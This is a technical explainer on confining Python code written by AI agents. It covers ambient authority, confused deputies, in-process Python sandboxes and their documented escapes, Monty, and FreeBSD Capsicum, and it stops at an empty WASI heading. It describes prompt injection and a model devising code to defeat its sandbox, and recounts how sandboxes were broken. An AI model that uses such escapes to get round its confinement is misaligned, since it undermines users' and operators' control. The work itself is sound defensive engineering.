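# Sandboxing Untrusted Python Code from AI Agents with Capability-Based File Restrictions

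## What an agent's Python code can reach, and what a capability is

Sandboxing means running a program under limits that it cannot lift, so that a fault or an attack in it does little damage to the rest of the computer. The programs here are Python code that AI agents write and then run. An AI agent is a language model with a set of tools, such as web search or a command line, and a loop that returns each tool's result to the model so that it can choose the next step. Running code is one of the most useful of these tools, but it is risky. Wang and Zheng (2026) point out in *Sandlock*, a paper on the Linux sandbox of that name, that agents routinely execute code that no human has reviewed.

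Capability-based file restriction is one way to sandbox such code. Whoever starts the Python program supplies a short list of files and directories that it may read or write, and the operating system blocks access to everything else. The approach borrows from capability systems, which are operating systems and programming languages in which a program can access only the resources it has been given. "Untrusted code" here means code that may do harm through error, injected instructions or a malicious dependency, and that needs confining regardless of what its author intended.

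### One line of Python

Suppose a developer, Ana, asks an agent on her Linux laptop to plot some sales figures, and the script that the agent writes happens to include this line:

```python
key = open("/home/ana/.ssh/id_ed25519").read()
```

The file holds Ana's SSH private key, which she uses to log in to servers and upload code. The key isn't needed for the plot, but the line still works because of what happens between the interpreter and the disk.

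A running program is a process. It has its own memory, and the kernel, the core of the operating system, keeps a record about it. That record includes a user ID, an integer that identifies the account the process runs for. According to the Linux manual's *credentials(7)*, a child process starts with copies of its parent's user and group IDs, and it normally keeps them when it switches to running a different program. So when Ana's shell starts the agent and the agent starts Python, Python runs with Ana's user ID.

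The interpreter adds no permission check. In CPython, the standard implementation of Python, Stutzbach's C code for file objects turns the mode (here the default, reading) into numeric flags and passes the path to the C library's function `open()`. That function makes a system call, which is a program's request to the kernel. An ordinary process can reach a file on disk only through system calls. On current Linux systems, `open()` makes the system call named `openat`, as the Linux manual's *open(2)* notes, and anyone filtering system calls by name needs to know this.

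Now the kernel has a path, a string that names a file by the directories leading to it. The Linux manual's *path_resolution(7)* describes how the kernel follows it. Because the path begins with a slash, the kernel starts at the process's root directory. It looks up `home` there, then `ana` inside `home`, then `.ssh` inside `ana`, and at each step the process needs search permission on the directory. If a component is a symbolic link (a file that redirects to another path), the kernel follows it, up to a limit of 40 links for the whole path. When the kernel reaches the key file, it checks the file's permission bits.

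Those bits come in three groups of three, with one bit each for reading, writing and executing. The first group applies if the process's user ID matches the file's owner, the second if one of its group IDs matches the file's group, and the third otherwise. SSH keys normally have the strictest useful setting, which is read and write for the owner and nothing for anyone else. But the process has Ana's ID and Ana owns the file, so the first group applies and the kernel allows the read. The setting keeps out other people with accounts on the laptop, but not programs that Ana starts herself. If she had run the agent as root, the administrator account, the kernel would have skipped the permission check for reading.

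Python gets back a file descriptor, a small nonnegative integer that indexes the process's table of open files. The kernel always picks the lowest free number, and 0, 1 and 2 conventionally stand for standard input, output and error, so the key's descriptor may well be 3. The kernel checks permission before it returns the descriptor. Later reads identify the file only by this number, and the descriptor keeps pointing to the same file even if someone deletes the path or makes it refer to something else.

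The script never presented a credential. It named a file, and the kernel granted access based on its record of who had started the process. This is called ambient authority, which *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines as authority "that is exercised, but not selected, by its user". The paper gives `open()` on Unix as an example and compares it to a world of doors without keys, where a door opens if the person walking up to it is worthy. Ana's script can open nearly every file in her home directory, including those in her browser profile and other projects, though the task needed only one file of sales figures.

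### Access lists and capabilities

Textbooks often introduce the alternatives with the access matrix, a table that Butler Lampson described in 1971. Each row is a subject, meaning a person or program that acts, and each column is a resource.

| | Ana's key | sales.csv | holidays.txt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | read, write | read, write | read |
| Ben | nothing | read | read, write |

Storing each column of the table with its file produces a set of access control lists, or access lists for short. Unix permission bits are a crude access list with three entries. Storing each row with its subject instead gives every subject a list of capabilities. The two layouts appear to hold the same information, and many people have concluded that the two designs are equivalent.

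Miller and colleagues call this the Equivalence Myth. They object that the table leaves out how subjects and resources refer to each other. An access list is stored with the file and has to name the subjects it admits, so somebody has to keep those names up to date. That is hard when subjects constantly appear and disappear, so designers tend to choose user accounts as subjects because they last longer. Miller and colleagues knew of no access-list system in which individual processes were separate subjects. This is a problem with agents because the permission bits on the key file apply to Ana's account and provide no way to distinguish her text editor from a script that a model wrote four seconds ago.

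The other half of the objection concerns how a program identifies a file. Access lists require a separate, shared set of names, which on Unix are paths. A path grants no permission; any program can contain the string `/home/ana/.ssh/id_ed25519`, and the kernel decides whether to allow access based on the caller's identity. A capability is a reference that both names a resource and carries the right to use it, so any program that holds one can use the resource, regardless of the caller's identity. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016) modelled both kinds of system as small programming languages and proved them fundamentally different.

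The file descriptors on Ana's laptop are already close to capabilities. A process cannot gain access by guessing a descriptor's number, because the number only has meaning in that process's own table. According to lecture slides from UT Austin's *The Confused Deputy*, a process gets a descriptor it did not open itself either by inheriting it from its parent or by receiving it explicitly from another process. Miller and colleagues call descriptors only "nearly" capabilities, chiefly because an access list controls the Unix socket, the channel for passing descriptors between processes. Capsicum, a FreeBSD feature, turns descriptors into full capabilities.

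Python's `open()` supports both models. Given a path, it behaves as above, so `open("/home/ana/sales.csv")` works because of Ana's identity. Given an integer, as in `open(3)`, Stutzbach's code skips the C library's `open()` and wraps a descriptor that the process already holds. If the process doesn't hold that descriptor, the call fails.

### Hardy's compiler

The difference matters for convenience, and also because access lists make one kind of failure hard to avoid. The standard example is a story that Hardy told in *The Confused Deputy* (1988) and called nearly true. It comes from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

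Tymshare kept its Fortran compiler in a directory named SYSX. The compiler maintained a file there named STAT, with statistics about which language features people used, so the staff gave the compiler a special licence to write files in SYSX. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. One day a user chose BILL, the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had the licence, and the billing information was lost.

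Hardy then considers the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write output files in other directories, but users have good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to SYSX, but somebody with proper access might want output there, and the directory did not have that name when the programmers wrote the code. It could refuse to write to BILL, but that was not the only sensitive file in the directory. The output code was correct until somebody added the licence, in a different place and for a different purpose.

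Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler running with authority from two sources, its user and its licence, with no way to specify which to use for a given write. Tymshare tried a new system call for switching between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities. When Hardy last counted, the rule for whether a program could open a file contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

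A program like the compiler is a confused deputy because it has more access than its caller, and the caller induces it to use that access on the caller's behalf. With capabilities, the compiler would hold one reference to STAT and receive another from the user for the debugging output. A user without a capability for BILL could not pass one to the compiler. The UT Austin slides describe the same fix using file descriptors, where a launcher process with limited authority opens the debugging file and passes the descriptor to the compiler.

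Capabilities make the mistake easier to avoid but don't rule it out. Miller and colleagues describe a deputy that holds different keys for different purposes but tries every key until one fits, which makes it as easy to fool as the compiler was.

### The other Linux "capabilities"

Linux uses the word "capability" for something unrelated. Traditional Unix had one all-powerful account, root. Since version 2.2, the Linux kernel has divided root's privileges into units that a process can hold separately, which are listed in the manual page *capabilities(7)*. For example, `CAP_CHOWN` lets a process change the ownership of files, and `CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE` lets it bypass their permission bits. Miller and colleagues do not count these as capabilities in the older sense because they come from a fixed set and refer to no particular file. The manual also describes an "ambient" set of privileges, which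 a process keeps when it starts a new unprivileged program, but this is unrelated to ambient authority.

The mix-up can do practical harm. Common hardening advice is to "drop all capabilities" before running untrusted code. The advice is sound, but it would not have stopped Ana's script from reading the key, because the script passed the ordinary owner check, which requires none of these privileges.

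### Why path rules are only capability-style

Most file sandboxes a Python developer is likely to meet use path rules. A path rule grants stated rights, such as reading or writing, on one file or on everything beneath a directory. Landlock, a Linux kernel feature, is the main example. Ana's script still calls `open()` with a string, and the kernel still walks the path and checks the permission bits, but it then also checks whether a rule covers the file. No rule covers the key, so the call to open it fails.

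In a pure capability system, by contrast, a program can get a capability only by starting with it, being passed it, or creating the object it refers to, according to a mailing-list post about *Capability Myths Demolished* signed Bill. To make Java meet this requirement, Bill would remove the library's file class, because it lets any code turn a string into a file. While path rules let a program request any file and rely on the system to refuse, a program in a pure capability system cannot request Ana's key because it has no global name for it.

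So path rules provide part of what capabilities provide. They restrict one process and its children rather than a whole user account, so a user can run a program with a small subset of their own access. But the process still has ambient authority over everything on the list. Suppose Ana's script may write to a results folder and an audit log, and it takes the name of its output file from a spreadsheet cell. Whoever fills in the spreadsheet can enter the log's path. The kernel allows writes to both places and cannot distinguish the intended one, so Hardy's accident can happen again, though only within the listed paths.

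Path rules are an attractive compromise because they let Python libraries and Python's own `import` statement keep opening files by name. A system without global names would require changes to much of the existing code.

### What the sandbox has to withstand

An agent's code can do harm in several ways. The most ordinary is a mistake, such as the unintended `rm -rf` that Wang and Zheng mention, which deletes a directory and everything in it. In prompt injection, a web page, a file or a tool's output contains instructions, and the model writes code that follows them. Even when the model behaves correctly, its code may install a malicious package. A human attacker or the model itself may also devise code to defeat the sandbox.

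In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) regard prompt injection, which gets most of the research attention, as one part of a much larger problem. They studied OpenClaw-type agents, which are open-source assistants that run on a user's own machine and gain abilities through "skills", bundles of instructions and sometimes programs that third parties publish. OpenClaw appeared in November 2025, and by the time of their paper in May 2026 it had more than 100 entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, 5 of them critical. In February 2026, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal had documented hundreds of malicious skills. These figures probably overstate the danger for an ordinary coding assistant. Pirch and colleagues excluded coding agents because they judged that the makers of those agents control them more tightly.

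One file restriction has to cover all of these cases, because the kernel receives the same `open()` request whatever the motive behind it. But a measure that catches accidents can be useless against code that is trying to get around it. For example, Sandlock can report the name of each program that the confined code tries to run, but Wang and Zheng treat the report only as a signal, because hostile code can rename a tool or write its own version. The restriction should therefore be designed to hold even when the code is actively looking for a gap.

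Any such plan has to trust the kernel, which enforces the restrictions. If the design has a supervisor, a process outside the sandbox that decides on requests or carries them out for the confined code, the supervisor must be trusted too, and it could easily become a confused deputy. The plan also has to trust whoever writes the policy, the list of what the code may reach. A policy that grants all of `/home/ana` gives the code access to the key, even if the kernel enforces that policy correctly.

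Wang and Zheng also trust the agent runtime, the program that calls the model and launches its tools. This is a big assumption, because in all four agents that Pirch and colleagues tested, the file-access check ran at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming messages. An attacker who took over that code would be well placed to switch off the check. Pirch and colleagues' own scheme treats the model as an untrusted user whose every action must be mediated. Trusting the runtime is compatible with distrusting the model if neither the model nor the code it writes can reach the part of the runtime that sets the policy.

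Wang and Zheng do not try to defend against kernel flaws, side channels (leaks through timing and similar traces), attackers who already have administrator rights on the machine, or deliberate exhaustion of the kernel's resources. Protecting against kernel flaws requires a further barrier around the sandbox, such as a virtual machine, which runs the untrusted code on a separate kernel.

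## Why Python cannot safely restrict itself

The Python interpreter carries out every line of an agent's script, so it looks like a natural place to restrict the script. Many agent programs are Python programs and have an interpreter running already. Their developers could run the model's code in that same interpreter after taking away the dangerous functions. The design needs no help from the operating system, adds almost no delay and works the same way on Linux, macOS and Windows. A minimal version takes one line:

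```python
exec(script, {"__builtins__": {"print": print, "sum": sum, "len": len}})
```

`exec` runs a string as Python code, and the dictionary supplies the global names that the code can use. Its `__builtins__` entry normally holds well over a hundred functions and types, including `open`, but here it holds only three. Ana's script would stop at the line that opens her SSH key, with an error about an unknown name.

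Restrictions enforced within Python can stop a script from opening the wrong file by mistake, but they can't reliably stop code that looks for a way around them, at least in CPython.

### What stays within reach

The dictionary removes the name `open`, but the function is still in memory because the interpreter and its library need it. Python also lets running code inspect almost everything around it, which is called introspection. A value refers to its class, a class refers to related classes, and a function refers to the global names of the module that defined it. Code can follow these references from a harmless object to a powerful one. Giving a script one object therefore gives it everything reachable from that object, which is far more than the developer meant to grant.

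Deleting the powerful functions is not an option either. *PEP 578* (Steve Dower, 2018), a design document for a change to Python, gives the example of compiling text into bytecode, the instructions that the interpreter runs. Sandbox designers would want to remove this ability, but Python needs it to import modules from source code. If any part of it remains, untrusted code has too many indirect ways to reach it.

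Rules written in Python also do not apply to native code, which is machine instructions compiled from C or a similar language. Much of Python's standard library and most scientific packages contain native code, which runs in the interpreter's process and shares its memory. The standard module `ctypes` lets Python code call C functions and change memory directly, including the memory that holds any restrictions inside the interpreter.

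Bugs in the interpreter can also let untrusted code escape the sandbox. In *The pysandbox project is broken*, Victor Stinner (2013) complained that there were too many ways to crash Python using common types and functions. A crash often means that the interpreter has misused memory, which an attacker can sometimes exploit to take control of the process. The kernel cannot enforce the sandbox's restrictions at that point, because it does not distinguish trusted from untrusted code within a process.

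### From rexec to pysandbox

Python's standard library once included this design as a module called `rexec`. Python's old documentation, *Restricted Execution*, describes trusted code creating a "padded cell" in which untrusted code runs and can reach sensitive resources only through interfaces that the trusted code defines. Python's *rexec* explains that a class named `RExec` offered restricted versions of `exec`, `eval` and `import`, and that developers could adjust the list of modules and functions deemed safe. A companion module, `Bastion`, limited access to individual objects.

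The problem became acute when Python merged its built-in types with programmer-defined classes. In *Security and the rexec module*, Germano (2003) relayed a notice that nobody had updated `rexec` for the new classes or ever audited it exhaustively. In *Expect problems with PL/Python and Python version 2.2.3+ & 2.3+*, Python's creator, Guido van Rossum, wrote that the problem lay deep in the code for the merger and that he expected a fix to require serious rethinking of its security implications. He still hoped somebody would do the work, but nobody had signed up. Python 2.3 shipped with both modules disabled.

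Stinner tried again in 2010. A developer called Tav had written a small sandbox that hid sensitive attributes from untrusted code, and had challenged Python's core developers to break it, which they quickly did. Stinner still thought the idea worth pursuing, so he added more protections and released the result as pysandbox 1.0 that June. It ran a chat bot on a French Python channel, where the main users were hackers testing the sandbox.

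The first hole appeared after three months. Untrusted code could replace the sandbox's own functions by modifying the `__builtins__` dictionary. Stinner wanted to use a special read-only type instead, but CPython required a real dictionary, so he blocked the common ways of modifying dictionaries, including `del d[key]`. Almost immediately, someone found a method he had missed, and more holes followed seven months later.

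In late 2013, participants in a security challenge found two vulnerabilities in pysandbox in less than a day. One let untrusted code use an error's traceback, the record of which functions were running when the error occurred, to reach the trusted code and its global names. The other involved `compile()`, which turns source text into bytecode. When the text contains a syntax error, Python displays the offending line from the source file, and participants used this to read files on the disk line by line. Version 1.5.1 blocked both vulnerabilities.

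The `compile()` flaw convinced Stinner that pysandbox was "broken by design". He had blocked `open()` and the constructor for file objects, but an apparently unrelated function still read files. He argued that a security product needs a small body of code that people can audit, but the security of pysandbox depended on the whole core of Python. Two directories of the Python 3.4 source alone held more than 126,000 lines of C, and one bug anywhere could defeat the sandbox.

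He also thought it useless in practice. Each protection disabled some ordinary Python features, and none could be safely switched off. He eventually would not recommend it for anything more complex than evaluating `1+(2*3)`. He advised putting the entire Python process inside an external sandbox, for example with seccomp, a Linux feature that filters system calls.

Not everyone on python-dev, the core developers' mailing list, agreed that Python could not be sandboxed. Steven D'Aprano asked whether Stinner meant only CPython, and whether someone should create a separate Python implementation designed for sandboxing from the start. Fijalkowski (2013) replied in *The pysandbox project is broken* that PyPy, another Python implementation, already had a working sandbox that provided both the full language and security. His two-sentence reply included no test results. It also conflicts with Stinner's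 view less than it seems to, because Stinner had himself pointed to PyPy and described its sandbox as something like a portable seccomp. Such a sandbox controls the program's requests to the outside and does not try to hide objects from one another.

The argument came up again in a later forum thread, *Extending subinterpreters with sandboxing capabilities*. Its opening post proposed separate restrictions for each subinterpreter, which is one of several Python interpreters running in the same process. A core developer replied that every subinterpreter still contains the full power of the runtime and is just as hard to sandbox. On this view, sandboxing the Python language is feasible, but not from inside CPython. One critic repeatedly asked for a problem that was unsolvable in principle, and nobody quite supplied one. The developers answered that a secure Python might be possible, but would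 need a massive rewrite and might no longer be recognisable as Python. Python's designers had assumed that programmers could be trusted, so even its protective features mostly guard against accidents. One participant summarised the consensus as "Run the Python process in a sandbox, don't run a sandbox in Python", and several recommended WebAssembly or containers.

### Audit hooks

Python 3.8 added a feature that invites another attempt. An audit hook is a function that the interpreter calls just before certain sensitive operations. It receives the name of the event and its arguments, which for opening a file are the path, the mode and some flags. Other events cover imports, compilation, network connections, direct access to the records of running functions, and uses of `ctypes`. If the hook raises an exception, the operation stops. A file restriction therefore seems to take only a few lines:

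```python
def guard(event, args):
    if event == "open" and not allowed(args[0]):
        raise PermissionError(args[0])

sys.addaudithook(guard)
```

Hooks look irreversible because the `sys` module has a function for adding a hook but none for removing or replacing one, and an attempt to add another raises its own event. This suits a security monitor, which is of little use if an intruder can turn it off with one call. For a similar reason, Dower rejected a separate `audit` module, which an attacker could have replaced with a dummy by adding a single line to the right file.

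But the function is missing only from the public interface. The hook and the interpreter's list of hooks are in the process's own memory, so code that can write to that memory can alter them. The list of events is also a weakness. In March 2021, Stinner (vstinner, 2021) wrote on Python's bug tracker that the organisers of a hacking contest had built a sandbox from audit hooks, and that Python's security team had then received reports of several supposed vulnerabilities. He did not think Python needed to fix them. He explained that audit events form a deny list, so any operation that the developers forgot to report is a way around it. An allow list forbids such operations by default.

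After Stinner asked for a clearer warning in the documentation, *Clarify in docs that sys.addaudithook is not for sandboxes* (Dower, 2022) added one in November 2022, stating that malicious code can "trivially disable or bypass" hooks added from Python. Anyone who relies on hooks for security should at least add them from C before the interpreter starts, and remove or closely watch modules such as `ctypes`. Dower originally proposed hooks mainly for logging, but allowed that they could provide some level of sandboxing. They remain useful for logging because they can record what the Python program was doing when it opened a file, while an operating system's log may show only that a process opened it.

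### A restricted interpreter on top of CPython

Agents have revived the old design, because a model that acts by writing short scripts needs somewhere to run them many times an hour. A well-known example is the local executor in smolagents, Hugging Face's agent library. It parses the model's code into a syntax tree instead of passing it to `exec`. According to Hugging Face, it then carries out the tree operation by operation, which lets it check each step. According to *Secure code execution*, an early Hugging Face tutorial, the executor permits only the imports on a list that the developer supplies, and it caps the number of operations to stop endless loops. A later release also inspects return values, and Hugging Face named `os.system` and `subprocess` among the things it blocks.

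The executor is nonetheless a Python program running on CPython. It handles ordinary CPython objects, and any library function it permits runs with the user's full authority. Its vulnerability record resembles that of pysandbox. NVD's *CVE-2025-5120 Detail*, a July 2025 entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a flaw that let attackers run arbitrary code through modules and functions the executor allowed. Version 1.17.0 fixed it. According to GCVE, another public database, a second flaw, rated "high" in severity, affected every version before 1.21.0. Hugging Face tried to fix it in version 1.21.0 by blocking calls to "dunder" methods, which have double underscores around their names and give access to Python's inner workings. In March 2026, NVD's *CVE-2026-4963 Detail* recorded that this second fix was incomplete in a development build of version 1.25.0.

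Hugging Face does not claim that the executor can contain hostile code. The early tutorial called it "not watertight" and explained that a model with permission to use an image library could fill the disk by saving thousands of pictures. The tutorial also reported that the developers had used the executor widely without ever observing damage, which is decent evidence about accidents but very little evidence about attacks. Hugging Face's *Python code executors*, the reference for version 1.26.0, states more bluntly, "It is not a security sandbox", and directs developers with untrusted code to the library's remote executors, which run the code in a container or a virtual machine.

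### An interpreter with no file access

Monty comes much closer to D'Aprano's suggestion. It is a small Python interpreter written in Rust by Pydantic, a company known for a Python data validation library, and it does not run on CPython. Monty is attractive for agents because it is fast. Pydantic's *Monty* reports that getting a fresh sandbox and running `1 + 1` takes 0.8 milliseconds, compared with 195 milliseconds for a local Docker container, although the Monty figure comes from a pool of processes that are already running.

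The design in Pydantic's *Security Model* starts from no ambient authority. By default, a script can access only the clock and a source of randomness. The interpreter, Monty, contains no operation that opens a file. When a script calls `open()`, Monty suspends the script and describes the request to the host, the program that started it. The host decides what to do and resumes the script with the result. A developer can grant access to a directory by mounting it at a virtual path such as `/data`. The host then opens a descriptor for the real directory once and performs every file operation relative to that descriptor, so that neither `..` nor a symbolic link can lead outside the directory.

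Monty's design answers the objection from introspection. A script can't reach a function that opens arbitrary files by following references between objects, because Monty has no such function. Nothing in the sandbox can call native code either. The design also shrinks the audit that Stinner thought impossible. Pydantic directs security reviewers mainly to the code that manages objects in memory and the code that enforces mounts.

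Bugs in the Monty interpreter can still defeat its restrictions. In April 2026 Pydantic offered $5,000 to anyone who could read a secret from a server protected by Monty alone. *Hack Monty* (Hewitt, 2026) reports that a researcher did so in less than 48 hours. Monty's garbage collector, which frees memory a program no longer needs, could free a list while the interpreter was still sorting it, and an attacker could then put their own data in its place. Rust normally prevents this kind of mistake, known as a use-after-free, but Monty's developers had written a few sections in Rust's `unsafe` mode, where the programmer is responsible for some of the safety guarantees that the compiler normally provides. One of those sections relied on the garbage collector being correct. Version 0.0.16 fixed the bug.

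A second round, with double the bounty, began on May 30, and Pydantic's *Hack Monty Round 3 & Round 2 results* reports no escapes. That is encouraging, but failed attacks can't show that no flaw remains. Colvin (2026) acknowledged this in *Hack Monty 2* when discussing the first round, in which about 650 IP addresses sent about 1.5 million requests.

Between the announcements of the two later rounds, Pydantic also moved Monty into separate worker processes. A crash now ends the worker and leaves the host running, and each worker starts with no environment variables, so it doesn't inherit passwords stored in the host's environment. Pydantic marked the November 2026 release as stable, but the documentation for that release, Pydantic (2026), still warns that hostile input may crash a worker. Separate processes also don't restrict file access by themselves, and Pydantic says the open-source version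 uses no container, seccomp filter or virtual machine. If a script on Ana's laptop took over a worker through a new memory bug, the kernel would let it read the SSH key unless a kernel restriction around the worker blocked it.

The host can also give the script too much access. A developer can supply functions for the script to call, and these run in the host process with all its authority. If one of them accepts any path and returns the file's contents, the script can use it to bypass the sandbox and read any file the host can. The host is then a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. Pydantic advises developers to check the arguments as they would any untrusted input.

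This approach means that Monty supports only part of Python. According to Pydantic's *Limitations*, it has no generator functions, metaclasses, custom exception classes or decorators on methods, and it rejects `del`, which Stinner also had to restrict. Pydantic deliberately left out `socket`, `subprocess` and `ctypes`, and has not implemented other modules such as `enum` and `logging`. Most of the missing syntax produces an error before any code runs, which gives the model a chance to rewrite its script. Willison's *pydantic-monty investigation* (2026) also found that unsupported features generally failed cleanly.

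The larger loss is third-party packages, which Monty cannot install. Ana's script could read her sales figures with the `csv` module and add them up, but it could not import Matplotlib to draw the plot, so the host would have to provide a plotting function. This limitation is reasonable for short scripts that mostly call a few tools. For coding agents that install packages, run build tools or work through a real file system, Pydantic's *Agent Sandboxes* recommends a container or a virtual machine instead. Those jobs need all of CPython, including its native code and introspection, so they have to be restricted from outside the process.

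## Open file descriptors as capabilities: Capsicum and WASI

The kernel can restrict all of CPython, including its native code. The approach closest to a pure capability system takes away global file names, so the kernel would not look up the path of Ana's SSH key. Her script could use only the file descriptors its process already held, and could open other files only beneath directories it held descriptors for.

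Capsicum, part of the Unix-like operating system FreeBSD since version 9.0, uses open file descriptors as capabilities. Capability systems had mostly stayed in research, and Watson, Anderson and colleagues (2010) wanted to give ordinary developers a way to adopt them. Capsicum therefore keeps the existing Unix system calls where it can, so that developers can convert one program at a time.

### Entering capability mode

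A program that uses Capsicum starts with its user's full authority and opens everything it will need. Opening a directory returns a descriptor that later lookups can start from. The system call `openat` takes this descriptor and a relative path, so `openat(4, "march.csv")` opens `march.csv` in the directory that descriptor 4 refers to.

The program then narrows each descriptor, because an ordinary descriptor permits more than its mode suggests. Watson and colleagues point out that a process with a read-only descriptor can still call `fchmod` to change the file's permission bits. Capsicum divides the possible operations into separate rights, about 60 in the 2010 version, and a program calls `cap_rights_limit` to keep only the ones it needs. According to FreeBSD's *RIGHTS(4)*, a process can reduce a descriptor's rights but never expand them, and a file opened with `openat` inherits the rights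 of the directory descriptor. Narrowing one directory descriptor therefore restricts every file the program later opens through it.

Finally, the program calls `cap_enter()`, which puts the process into capability mode. The process cannot leave this mode, and its future children start in it. The kernel now denies access to global namespaces, which are sets of names that all processes share, such as file paths, process IDs and network addresses. It also blocks access to most system settings. According to FreeBSD's *CAPSICUM(4)*, a process in capability mode may query about 60 of more than 15,000. If the program later needs another file, a helper outside the sandbox can open it and pass in the descriptor.

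Stinner had complained that pysandbox's security depended on the whole core of Python. Capsicum also depends on a large body of code, the FreeBSD kernel, but Watson and colleagues put the most important checks in two kernel functions. The first handles all path lookups and blocks global file names. The second converts descriptor numbers into the kernel's own references and checks rights. They also made every caller of the second function state which rights it needs, so the compiler could find any caller they had missed.

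### Absolute paths and ".."

`openat` alone does not confine a program, because it ignores the directory descriptor when the path is absolute and can follow `..` out of the directory. FreeBSD's *OPEN(2)* states that in capability mode the kernel refuses absolute paths, any `..` that leads outside the starting directory, and symbolic links that would have either effect. The kernel also refuses plain `open()` and lookups relative to the current working directory.

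The 2010 version of Capsicum had a stricter rule for `..`, banning it everywhere, even in a harmless path such as `plots/../march.csv`. Refusing `..` only at the top of the permitted directory would have been simpler but unsafe, because two cooperating sandboxes could defeat that check by rearranging directories while the kernel was following a path. Watson and colleagues considered cleverer solutions, such as forbidding some renames, but judged them riskier than a ban.

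FreeBSD relaxed the ban on `..` in November 2016. In *svn commit*, Belousov (2016) made the kernel record the directories it passes through during a lookup and allow `..` only when it leads back to one of them. He left the feature off by default until developers had verified it further, and excluded network file systems because a remote server might help a local process escape. FreeBSD later enabled `..` lookups by default on both local and network file systems, though an administrator can still disable either.

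### What the first conversions cost

Watson and colleagues converted four existing programs:

| Program | Lines added | Change |
|---|---|---|
| tcpdump, which displays network traffic | 2, or about 10 with narrowed rights | enters capability mode before it reads any packets |
| dhclient, which obtains a network address | 2 | adds capability mode to an existing sandbox |
| gzip, which compresses files | 409 | moves compression into a separate sandboxed process |
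| Chromium, the web browser | about 100 | narrows descriptors and confines the processes that display pages |

The differences come mostly from how each program was already structured. tcpdump opens everything at the start and then runs a loop, so the developers only had to insert a call between the two. gzip opens files throughout its run, so they had to split it into a trusted part that opens files and a confined part that receives the descriptors. The added code made gzip about 16% larger and introduced a bug. The compression level was a global variable that never reached the confined process, so the sandboxed gzip used the wrong algorithm. This at first looked like an improvement because it ran faster than the original.

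The paper also compares the 100 lines of code that Capsicum needed to sandbox Chromium with the totals for other sandboxes, including 22,350 lines on Windows and 11,301 for seccomp on Linux. These figures are a poor guide to the systems available today. Seccomp in 2010 allowed almost nothing except reading, writing and exiting, so Chromium needed elaborate code to forward every other request. The paper also acknowledges that the Capsicum change could be so small only because Chromium's developers had already divided the browser into processes.

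Capsicum's overhead was low. On a 1.86 GHz Intel Xeon, the rights check added about 0.06 microseconds to each operation on a descriptor, making a very short system call about 10% slower and a read of 10,000 bytes about 4% slower. Entering capability mode took 1.2 microseconds. Starting a separate process took much longer, adding 2.37 milliseconds to each launch of the sandboxed gzip. For files of around 512 KB, the sandboxed and unsandboxed versions of gzip were within 5% of each other. These delays would be negligible for an agent running a script for several seconds.

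### A script with two directories

Suppose Ana moves her work to a FreeBSD machine. She wants the agent's script to read files in `sales` and write to `results`, and to reach nothing else. A small trusted extension module, written in C and loaded by Python before the script runs, could set this up:

```c
int data = open("/home/ana/sales", O_RDONLY | O_DIRECTORY);
int out = open("/home/ana/results", O_RDONLY | O_DIRECTORY);
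cap_rights_t r;

cap_rights_init(&r, CAP_LOOKUP, CAP_READ, CAP_SEEK, CAP_FSTAT);
cap_rights_limit(data, &r);

cap_rights_init(&r, CAP_LOOKUP, CAP_CREATE, CAP_WRITE,
                CAP_SEEK, CAP_FTRUNCATE, CAP_FSTAT);
cap_rights_limit(out, &r);

cap_enter();
```

Unix does not let programs open a directory for writing, so both calls to `open` use the read-only flag, and the rights determine what the script can do in each directory. `CAP_LOOKUP` lets the script use a descriptor as the starting point of a path. `CAP_SEEK` lets it move within a file, and `CAP_FSTAT` lets it query a file's size and type, as Python's file objects do. `CAP_FTRUNCATE` lets it empty an existing file, as Python does when it opens one in mode `"w"`. The output directory lacks `CAP_READ`, so the script cannot list old results or read them back. Real code must also check that each call succeeded, because a failed `cap_enter()`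 leaves the process unrestricted.

If the module passes the number in `data` to Python, the script can use it through the `opener` argument of Python's own `open()`:

```python
def in_data(path, flags):
    return os.open(path, flags, dir_fd=data)

open("march.csv", opener=in_data)           # works
open("march.csv", "w", opener=in_data)      # fails: no right to write
open("../.ssh/id_ed25519", opener=in_data)  # fails: leaves the directory
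open("/home/ana/.ssh/id_ed25519")           # fails: global name
```

This also helps prevent the accident that path rules allow, in which text in a spreadsheet cell causes the script to write its output to the audit log. The script looks up the cell's text relative to `out`, so if the log is in another directory with its own descriptor, no text in the cell can lead to it.

The list of descriptors has to be complete, though, because the process keeps everything that was open when it entered capability mode, along with everything in its memory. In tcpdump, Watson and colleagues found that unrestricted access to the user's terminal could expose key presses, so they removed the right to read from it. Ana's module should close any descriptors the script doesn't need, and the process should never load her passwords.

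Rights also belong to the descriptor, not the file. According to FreeBSD's documentation, if a process is allowed to move or link files from one directory into another, a file it could not read in the first may become readable in the second. Neither directory in Ana's example allows this. Programs that save a file by writing a temporary copy and renaming it would need the renaming rights on `out`. Granting those rights is reasonable as long as `data` does not accept files from elsewhere.

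### Why Python's imports get in the way

The example leaves out a large practical problem with imports. When a script runs `import csv`, CPython goes through a list of directories, builds a path from each one and tries to open a file there. These paths are global names, so an import that needs a file fails after `cap_enter()` even though the file exists. Entering capability mode before Python starts doesn't help. Watson and colleagues explain that starting a program normally depends on global names too, because the program file contains the path of the linker that loads its libraries.

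Ana's trusted code could import everything in advance, since Python keeps loaded modules in memory and does not look for their files again. But that means identifying every module the script will need, including those that other modules load only when someone calls a particular function. Matplotlib, for example, loads some of its drawing code and its fonts on demand. tcpdump had the same problem in 2010. The library it used to look up internet names read its configuration file on first use, when the process was already in capability mode, so the lookups failed.

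Importing modules before `cap_enter()` also weakens the sandbox. A Python import runs the module's top-level code, so a malicious package imported this early runs with all of Ana's authority. This is acceptable for the standard library and packages she already trusts, but not for packages the agent chose.

A third option is to keep a read-only descriptor for the library directory and replace Python's importer with one that uses it. This works well enough for modules written in Python. Native modules are harder because CPython passes a path to the system's loader. Watson and colleagues had to supply a modified linker that finds libraries through directory descriptors. Libraries that open data files by name also need changes, or the script has to give them files that are already open.

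### WASI's preopened directories

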